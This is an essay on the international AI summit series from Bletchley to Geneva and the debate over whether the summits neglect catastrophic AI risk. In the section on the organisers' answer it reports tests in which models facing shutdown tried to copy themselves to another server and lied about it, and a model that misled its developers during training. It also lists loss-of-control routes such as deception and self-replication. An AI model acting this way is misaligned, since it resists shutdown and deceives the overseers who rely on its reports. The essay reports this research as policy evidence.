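# Can intergovernmental AI summits address catastrophic AI risk?

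## The AI summits and what they produce

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of AI. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since held one each, Switzerland is preparing the fifth, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The series is not based on a treaty, and any agreements that governments and companies make at a summit are voluntary.

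The early summits focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, and on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm. Later hosts chose broader agendas. Many safety researchers think this change pushed the worst dangers aside, while other people think the early focus on those dangers was a mistake.

The idea of an AI summit predates the alarm about frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces it to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 suggested holding a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. The summit took place four years late, after the release of ChatGPT, and on a different subject. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to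 find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

| Summit | Host | Stated theme or purpose | Endorsers of the government texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safe development of frontier AI | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' declaration: 10 states and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 states and the EU |
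| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Public interest AI; the future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance | 58 states on the closing day; 61 states, the EU and the African Union Commission two days later |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | "Demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth | 88 states and organisations at first; later 90 states, the EU and one UN fund |
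| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the UAE as co-chair | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | – |
| 2028 summit | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

Published counts of endorsers differ because governments can sign after a summit ends. For Paris, *Paris Summit* (The Brussels Times, 2025) counted 58 countries on the day, and *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (Climate Action, 2025) gave 61 two days later. For New Delhi, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed in the days after the summit. The longest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 names.

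Which countries endorse a summit text matters more than how many do. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the government texts from Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts but not the Paris one. The United States and China then both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. So the two powers that matter most for frontier AI have twice endorsed the same text, first the Bletchley Declaration, which speaks of catastrophic harm, and then the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention frontier AI. They can evidently agree on either sort of text, and a long list of signatures does not show that governments have agreed on anything demanding.

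### How a summit works

A government volunteers to host the next summit, and the current summit confirms the choice. In its January press release *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council offered to host in Geneva and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced there in February that Geneva had been chosen. The next host often helps run the current summit. India co-chaired the Paris summit with France, and the UAE will have the same role in Geneva, according to *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. This overlap provides some continuity, though each host still picks the name, theme and priorities of its own summit.

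The host decides much about a summit, as the preparations for Geneva show. In August 2026 the Swiss cabinet chose the theme and two priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the project, and put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The government wants private sponsors to contribute and has said that their money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. To save money, there will be no meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. This changes the format, since leaders held their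 own sessions at Bletchley and Seoul.

Neither Swiss priority mentions frontier AI or catastrophic risk, and the one on safety concerns how people use AI more than how companies build it. The agenda is still open, though. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a framework flexible enough to include new developments, and a series of preparatory events, the "Road to Geneva", where governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can push for their own topics. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, hopes to establish stable processes for international dialogue, which the summit series has so far lacked.

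Officials negotiate the main text before the leaders or ministers arrive. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that voting on the Paris statement ended on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened, with all member states in favour. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft of the New Delhi text, which went to EU delegations on 10 February 2026 with blanks for the endorsers' names. Fortune reported that the declaration came out a day later than expected, but the final version differs from that draft in little more than spelling, punctuation and grammar. It was probably too late to change the substance at the New Delhi summit itself.

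The negotiators work by loose consensus. No majority can bind a minority, and a government that dislikes the result can decline to endorse it. Hosts who want many signatories therefore have a reason to drop whatever the most reluctant government will not accept. They can also seek firmer wording from a smaller group, and at the first two summits the hosts did both. Alongside the broad Bletchley Declaration, ten states, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta met to discuss model testing, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. Only the same ten states and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

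The summits have few ways to check whether participants have kept earlier promises. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), "a limited number of participants" were asked to update the leaders' session on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. A signatory that has done nothing faces embarrassment at most. Lawyers call such arrangements soft law, meaning rules or promises that have no legal force and rely on reputation, habit or later legislation for their effect.

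### Declarations, company pledges and institutions

An AI summit can produce a declaration by governments, a set of pledges by companies, and a new institution or report. Different people are responsible for each, and each can fail in its own way. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating a summit as a single thing that works or fails.

A summit declaration is a non-binding text that governments endorse at the end of the meeting. Its value depends on how specific it is and whether governments later act on it. Its weakness is that a government can endorse a statement about risk without changing any policy.

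Companies sign their pledges separately from governments. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the best-known set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In New Delhi, companies made milder promises about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Outsiders can check whether a company published the document it promised, but it is much harder to find out whether the company would have published it without the pledge.

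The summits produce institutions and reports that outlast the meetings. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the smaller group of governments backed cooperation on the science of AI safety. Freshfields describes an accompanying plan for a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an independent review of the evidence, was also developed alongside the summits, and an interim version was ready for Seoul. Bodies like these can keep working after politicians lose interest, although a later government can cut their budgets or change their task.

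These differences limit how much the success or failure of one product can show about the others. For example, the network of institutes could be useful even if the declarations are empty, and a good scientific report is not evidence that companies will keep their pledges.

### What governments said about catastrophic risk

Critics of the later summits tend to measure them against Bletchley. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes two possible sources of danger in frontier models: deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second means roughly that a system does something its makers did not want and they cannot correct it. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that the models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic,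 harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The countries made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make their own risk-based policies, which could differ from country to country. They said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. No country promised to restrict a model or pass a law, and the only date in the plan was for a further meeting in 2024.

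The Bletchley signatories wrote about more than catastrophe. Before turning to frontier AI, they listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights, among other concerns, and called them all "critically important". They also supported help for developing countries. But the only agenda for action they set out was for frontier AI risk, and this is the part that both admirers and critics of Bletchley have in mind.

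In this debate, catastrophic risk includes mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The governments at Bletchley did not say how many deaths or how much damage would count as catastrophic. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives the clearest official examples, though ministers preferred the word "severe".

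Their example of misuse is a model that gives a non-state group meaningful help in making or acquiring a chemical or biological weapon. A small group that wants to produce a pathogen may lack the expertise. If a model can guide its members through the steps where they would otherwise fail, more people could carry out such an attack.

The ministers listed several routes to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. These routes include deception and circumventing safeguards. The most concrete is "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps changing there without human approval. Unlike misuse, loss of control can cause harm that nobody intends, and switching the system off may no longer stop it. The ministers thought the evidence on highly autonomous systems still needed work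 and asked for more data, but they accepted that preventing misuse and misalignment was necessary.

The most practical part of the Seoul statement concerns risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a company or government says that predefined measures must follow. Under the ministers' approach, evaluators would measure what a model can do in context and without safeguards, and a threshold would mark the point at which that capability could pose a severe risk. Crossing it would not by itself mean a ban. The ministers defined the danger as severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so a developer with good enough safeguards could presumably continue.

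Governments planned to identify these thresholds together with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but they did not promise to set any. Summit texts rarely include deadlines, and this one gave later critics something definite to check. However, it applied only to proposals, and the ministers described even those as an ambition. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* led with the claim that 27 nations had committed to work together on severe risks, which was accurate but could easily be read as a larger commitment.

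In the same week, companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments. Freshfields explains that these let each company decide for itself which risks were intolerable. The governments' plan also mattered because shared thresholds would have given outsiders a common standard for judging those decisions.

### Three meanings of crowding out

Crowding out means that one subject or activity takes agenda space, text, money or political attention that another would have had. People accuse the summits of this in three senses, so they often misunderstand one another.

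Safety researchers usually mean that other topics have displaced safety. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that governments left frontier AI out of the New Delhi Declaration and that the company pledges there dealt much less with severe risk than those from Seoul. This supports the claim that safety received less attention, but the new topics may not have been the cause. IAPS also reports that the United States used the summit to reject global governance of AI outright. With such an important government opposed, a declaration on half as many subjects might still have left out frontier AI.

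Critics of the early summits make the opposite charge, that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. The list of such harms in the Bletchley Declaration does not resolve their complaint, which is about how ministers' time and public money are spent as much as about the text. Both charges assume that attention is limited and that one subject gains only at another's expense. Both are weaker if a summit brings in officials and funds that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI.

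The remaining criticism is that summits displace stronger action, especially legislation, because ministers who can announce a voluntary agreement feel less pressure to pass laws. Returning to the Bletchley agenda would not answer this criticism. Britain is the obvious test case. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the government hosted the first summit and founded an AI safety institute but did not regulate the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not when they wrote. This sequence is consistent with the criticism but is weak evidence for it. By the same account, Britain's preference for regulating the uses of AI through existing regulators dates from 2018, so the summit cannot have created it. The summit may have helped that policy survive the alarm that followed ChatGPT, but showing this would require evidence that ministers seriously considered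 a law on frontier AI and dropped it because the summit had met the demand for action.

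## The view that the Paris summit abandoned catastrophic risk

Many people lost hope in the AI summits after the Paris summit in February 2025. They had seen Bletchley and Seoul as the start of a process in which governments would agree how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must act, and would then judge companies by that standard. In their view, France dropped this work and held an investment fair instead, just as AI was becoming more dangerous. These critics disagree about what the summit should have done, and even about whether the United States and the United Kingdom were right to refuse to sign its final statement.

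### What Seoul left for Paris

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then.

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* presented the event as building on the advances made at Bletchley and Seoul, so it is fair to measure Paris against them. It is less fair to blame France alone for the missing thresholds, because all the governments that had endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, including Britain and the United States, shared the ambition to set them and had almost nine months to work on it. None of the critics discussed here names a government that came to Paris with a proposal that the French turned down.

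### The summit and its statement

Britain limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from 30 countries. Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes. Sessions ran in parallel, and the agenda did not mention the possibility of AI escaping human control. The summit also included a business event at Station F, a start-up campus, and a DJ closed the first day at the Grand Palais, as Davies reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* (2025).

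The largest announcements were about investment. President Macron said that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised €50 billion on top of €150 billion that a group of companies and investors had pledged, CSIS reports. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that it was unclear how many years the French money would cover. These announcements show that investment was what the hosts most wanted from the event, but they don't prove that France gave up on safety, since a government can seek investment and still care about risk.

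Most of the safety discussion took place away from the main stage. CSIS says that many of the companies that signed commitments in Seoul had kept them by then, but none presented its framework at the summit, where they preferred to show new products. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, participants hastily organised presentations on company frameworks and emerging threats in hotels around the city. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report, the evidence review that grew out of Bletchley, took place in a back room.

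The summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sets priorities that include wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, and sustainability. A short paragraph near the end covers safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made at those summits. They also promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" (roughly, whether people can rely on news and other public information) and to continue work on transparency. The statement contains nothing about biological weapons, loss of control, frontier models or thresholds.

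The Paris statement has a few concrete items on subjects other than catastrophic risk. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy, backed a network of observatories on jobs, and reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Nine states also founded a platform for "public interest AI", which would support shared data, skills and computing power. So the hosts were willing to let a small group go ahead of the rest, as the British and Koreans had done with model testing, but they did this for public interest AI and not for risk thresholds.

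The French presidency's first list of signatories has 58 entries for states, but Estonia appears twice. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which brings the total to 58. The first list also has 15 other bodies, including the UN, the AI company Hugging Face and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. China signed, while the US and UK made the news for not signing. Wildeford noticed that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, were also missing.

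People who worry mainly about present-day harm also thought the statement lacked substance. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that it did not deal adequately with real-world risks and harms. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". According to UKTN (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the text had no tools for holding companies accountable. Some ethicists welcomed the move away from existential threats. But if France had given up catastrophic risk in exchange for firm action on discrimination or privacy, the text would have pleased people concerned with present-day harm more. Galissaire's explanation was that a draft for so many countries ends up with only what all of them can accept. That would explain much of the vagueness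 without any deliberate effort to drop safety, but it does not explain why frontier AI was also absent from the agenda.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

On the second day J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and he attacked European rules on online platforms and data protection. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the speech in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, including the line "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety."

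Vance also made an argument that applies to some critics of the summit. He said that when a large established company calls for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or protect the company from new competitors. Mowshowitz and Wildeford both answer that the biggest technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. They may be right about the industry as a whole, but an individual company can still gain from a particular rule.

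The speech cannot explain the statement's wording, which officials had settled earlier. Transformer, Shakeel Hashim's AI policy newsletter, had published a draft dated 30 January in *Leaked*, and the final text matches it almost word for word. Mowshowitz says the American delegation demanded the removal of any reference to serious risks and then refused to sign anyway. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who wrote that the Americans had forbidden any mention of AI's environmental harm, existential risk or the UN. In fact, the signatories referred to the UN repeatedly and discussed AI's energy use at some length. The Trump administration was ten days old on the date of the draft, so any American demands either came very early or had little effect.

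The United States gave no specific reason for refusing, according to Davies. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. After reading the leaked draft, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if the United States refused, Britain should consider refusing too.

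Britain declined to sign the statement because, a government spokesperson said, it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". According to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, the government agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

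Commentators doubted that the official explanation was the whole story. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes Britain's refusal partly to a wish to stay close to the United States, a motive that a British minister, Alex Norris, had denied, according to eWeek. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* instead suggests that Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley. The official explanation fits either reading. It resembles the safety critics' complaint but does not mention catastrophic risk, and a government that simply wanted to avoid annoying Washington could have used the same words.

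If both explanations are roughly true, the two governments wanted opposite changes. Firmer language on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded the Americans, given what Vance said.

### Unfinished work

Hashim argued that governments had made promises at the first two summits, and at the third neither kept them nor set out a plan for doing so. After the summit, in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, he accused Macron of turning the event into a showcase for French companies, above all Mistral, whose co-founders include Cédric O, a former French digital minister. He also thought France should have been helping the United States and China to negotiate. In his view, Paris showed that countries left to themselves put their own interests first, and that binding agreements are needed to solve this problem.

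The record supports him on thresholds. He exaggerates when he writes that Paris "ignored" the earlier promises "entirely", because the statement notes the voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz makes the same mistake when he says it contains nothing about previous commitments. The point about Mistral is weaker evidence, because a former minister's role at the company makes its influence on the agenda plausible but does not establish it.

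Wildeford makes a similar complaint, though he is much friendlier to AI development. He agreed with Vance on a good deal, including the dangers of excessive regulation, and he welcomed French investment because it would give the United States a democratic competitor. But he sees summits as a way to solve a collective action problem. No single company or government can decide how safe everyone's models should be, so governments need to meet, agree on the outcomes they want and press companies to improve their promises. In his view, Bletchley and Seoul did some of this but Paris did none.

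He credited the summit only with apparently spurring Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI to publish frameworks before it began. Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and he was troubled that nobody seemed to care. He wrote that voluntary promises work only if people are ready to shame the companies that break them. France was badly placed to do that as the summit's host because it was promoting Mistral as its national champion.

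### Ignored science

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, was more polite. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that the Paris summit had hosted important discussions, notably on health and the environment, but that their promise depended on facing the risks of frontier models realistically. He said the science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the chance to do so.

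Bengio was partly defending his own work, but around 100 experts wrote the report, and Wildeford notes that more than 30 countries, including France, had supported it. France then hosted the first summit after the report was completed and gave it no prominent place there. The Paris signatories did not mention it in their statement either. The complaint that leaders paid the report little attention is therefore well founded. It is harder to say whether they should have acted on it, because evidence that a risk exists is not enough to decide how much to spend on it.

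Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, called the leaked text's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reported. Before the summit, he had said that the downgrading of safety looked like a signal to businesses that France would not impose obligations on them. Negligence implies a duty to act on what was already known, so the strength of his charge depends on the evidence governments had at the time.

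### Too little urgency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known verdict, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". His full statement, which Anthropic published, covers more than safety. He predicted that AI systems would be like a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and he named three subjects that the next summit should put first.

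One was that democracies should stay ahead in AI so that authoritarian states cannot use it for military dominance. He wanted governments to pay more attention to the supply chain for chips and chip-making equipment. On security, he was concerned about terrorists misusing AI and about AI systems acting on their own. He welcomed the companies' safety plans but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them and to help measure the dangers, including through outside evaluators. Lastly, he thought governments should monitor how AI changes work and eventually make sure that everyone shares in the economic gains.

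Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in what he argued. It sells frontier models, and chip restrictions would hold back its Chinese competitors. It had published a safety policy in 2023, so a rule requiring other companies to disclose theirs would burden it relatively little. His prediction also makes the company's products sound more valuable. But Anthropic would have to submit to the outside tests he asked for, and Bengio and Russell, who do not run frontier AI companies, raised similar security fears. His interest is a better reason to doubt his timetable and his views on China than to dismiss the security argument.

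Amodei's priorities also conflict with those of other critics. Hashim wanted France to help bring the two great powers to an agreement, while Amodei wanted one to stay ahead of the other. It might be possible to do both, but a summit that tried to satisfy Amodei on chips would have had a harder time getting China to sign anything about safety.

### Better no statement at all

CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign the statement because it found the text vague and unambitious. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, called the statement "a step backwards" and said that countries had refused to sign because it was weak. This may be true of Britain, but it does not fit the reported US objections, and Vance's speech makes it even less likely to explain the US refusal.

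There is a reasonable case for the institute's advice. If governments endorse an empty text, they can claim to have dealt with the subject, and the next host has a lower standard to meet. Refusing to sign keeps the disagreement visible. But a government can refuse for any reason, and critics can't control how others interpret the refusal. Hashim counted the two refusals as part of the summit's failure, while Wildeford was glad of them.

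Mowshowitz thought the United States and Britain were right not to sign, though he thought the Americans had the wrong reasons. His criticism of the summit is the most severe of all. He considered "missed opportunity" far too mild, because he believed that governments had gone to Paris to coordinate against AI safety and were destroying the basis for later cooperation. He thought the companies' safety frameworks would probably be the concrete legacy of the summit series. He also thought people who wanted regulation had been right to hurry, because it might already have become politically impossible. He did not rule out future cooperation, but expected that it would probably require a crisis.

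Much of Mowshowitz's argument rests on Vance's speech, which is good evidence that the US government was hostile to the whole subject of AI safety. He has less evidence that the other governments coordinated against safety. Most of them signed a statement praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to undo the work of those summits.

### The organisers' answer

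Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations. In an interview before the summit, she said that France was broadening the conversation begun at Bletchley but had not caused the change in mood. She said the first summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when there was "a bit of a science fiction moment". In her view, companies had already made plenty of commitments, so the task was to make these consistent with one another and with existing law. She added that nobody could solve everything at once, and that the organisers wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed.

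Asked why the agenda left out AI systems escaping human control, she said there was no evidence of that risk "today". Transformer reports that she dismissed catastrophic risks in general as science fiction. But in this interview she was talking about loss of control and the mood of late 2023, and she did not rule out terrorists using AI to make a weapon.

Her answer depends on what counts as evidence. In December 2024 Apollo Research tested advanced models in an invented scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some of the models tried to copy themselves to another server, and some gave false answers when asked about it. In the same month Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed a model misleading its developers during training. These were artificial tests, and the attempts at copying failed. Bouverot could fairly have said in early 2025 that no AI system was known to have escaped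 human control in the real world. But her claim was stronger than that, and such experiments are evidence of a risk even before anything has gone wrong.

Bengio replied that the possible harm was so great that governments should take precautions without waiting for a consensus, as they have sometimes agreed to do for the environment. The critics and the organisers disagree mainly about this, and the summit's documents cannot settle it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or that governments could do nothing useful about it yet, could reasonably have spent those two days on jobs and energy. Bouverot's position is harder to defend on the Seoul thresholds, because governments had already planned to work on them, and that work would have suited her aim of making existing commitments fit together.

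The choice between promoting safety and spreading AI's benefits was also less stark than either side sometimes implied. Bengio said he fully supported the French aim of spreading those benefits to poorer countries. Before the summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that governments could connect the two aims by asking countries that received help with AI to follow good safety practices.

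Another defence is that useful safety work took place around the official programme. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of them devoted to loss of control. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists among them the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and discussions involving the national AI safety institutes. A working group on AI governance had also met for seven months beforehand. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the group brought together 29 states, seven technology companies and others, and that its survey of the field included safety frameworks. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) gives a favourable account of the discussions, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called them "really useful".

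Some people in Paris did talk about severe risks, so RUSI's claim that the summit "excised" them is fair only as a description of the main stage. But researchers can hold a conference without a summit. They cannot easily get the attention of ministers who have to agree on a text anywhere else, and Knott was left asking how the content of the side events could get into the agreements.

### What the critics have said since

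Soon after the summit, Amodei told the podcast *Hard Fork* that public officials should be careful what they said, because people would look back on it in 2026 and 2027. He added that some of those who spoke in Paris were "going to look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025). Wildeford wrote that the consensus about AI had changed every year since 2022, and he thought it would be quite different in 2026. But he expected India to repeat the French mistakes at the next summit unless someone prevented it, and the text of the New Delhi Declaration later proved him right.

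By then some campaigners had moved on to much stronger demands. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, former heads of state and Nobel laureates launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The proposal resembles the work on thresholds that Paris had left undone, except that the campaigners want binding rules. The Future of Life Institute went further in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

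Russell raised the subject again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, telling AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a "total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). Days later he spoke in Paris at a conference that UNESCO hosted with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), he argued that AI systems' behaviour and test results should already have prompted policymakers to act, and his examples included AI agents escaping human control or plotting to do so. In June 2026, after Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI systems and said it was considering a pause, the Future of Life Institute said that the world was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence".

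## The view that the focus on catastrophe was the distraction

Many people thought in 2023, and still think, that governments were wrong to devote the first summit, at Bletchley, to disasters that had not happened. Critics of the Paris summit assumed that this was the right subject.

Some people hold this view because of the harm AI already does, others because of the needs of countries that will never build a frontier model, and others because they suspect that fear of catastrophe benefits the largest AI companies. Any of these arguments could be sound even if the others fail.

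### The harm AI already does

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and other organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), a press release from Connected by Data, one of the letter's coordinators. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, another coordinator, said that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired, but working people had no seat at the table. In Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija warned Britain not to let speculation about existential threats come at the expense of people whose rights AI systems were already harming.

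A summit lasts a couple of days, so ministers can study only a few subjects. When AI has already caused harm, they have evidence and can act on it. In 2024 Amnesty researchers documented how an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana denied thousands of people help with food, income and housing. A government can find those people, restore their support and fix or scrap the system. It has no comparable way to check whether it has made an AI catastrophe less likely. The victims of such systems also tend to be poor and have little influence, so ministers may never hear about them unless someone puts the subject on the agenda.

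Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the day Bletchley opened. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she suggested that the harm was existential for an old man who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father who went to prison because of biased facial recognition. But she asked governments to address the "full spectrum" of risk, including both these harms and threats to humanity as a whole.

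In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the Paris summit as a chance to marginalise existential risk for good. He argued that policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the phrase "AI safety" because it could cover both those fears and more ordinary dangers. He thought the United States and Britain should have signed the Paris statement to settle the matter.

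However, MacCarthy's list of real and urgent risks begins with amateurs developing chemical or biological weapons and includes new kinds of cyberattack. He praised the British and American safety institutes for testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and wanted any such institute to test for bias too. His agenda would therefore keep most of what the Seoul ministers called severe risk and drop only the fear that AI escapes human control. By contrast, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the large technology companies, counts bioweapons among the future risks that took up too much of Bletchley. So people who agree that the early summits had the wrong focus may disagree about whether to keep testing models for help with weapons.

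### The countries that do not build frontier AI

India's case for a different kind of summit starts with how few countries make frontier models. Fortune reports that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI. A government without the chips or the companies has little influence over how others build these models, but it can do a lot to get useful tools into its own schools, farms and clinics.

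Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues make this case most fully in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026). They work at Carnegie India, a think tank that assisted one of the summit's working groups, so they are not neutral. They argue that the earlier summits neglected how AI can reach the people technology usually reaches last, who controls the chips and data, and how to stop governance from entrenching the lead of those who already have them. On this view, going without AI is also a harm. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) similarly attributes the turn from safety to adoption to widespread fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs.

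The early summits included some poorer countries, and India, China and the Philippines all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But the ten states behind the leaders' declaration in Seoul are all wealthy. Poor countries have good reason to care about severe risk, because an engineered pandemic would reach them too and their hospitals would cope worse. That does not answer the complaint about who chooses the subject, though. If governments that finally get a say prefer to talk about development, a safety researcher can disagree with them but can hardly claim to speak for them.

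People from these countries don't all want faster adoption, either. In Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026), Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, said, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down." Deshmukh and her co-authors doubt that the "Global South" has a common interest. Governments there compete for investment, and in the co-authors' view, India and others advertise their populations to AI companies as a source of customers and data. They also point out that India exports its own software platforms to other developing countries.

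### Who gains from fear

In the 2023 letter to Sunak, the signatories also made an accusation about motives, writing that the frontier systems under discussion were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, reproduced the passage.

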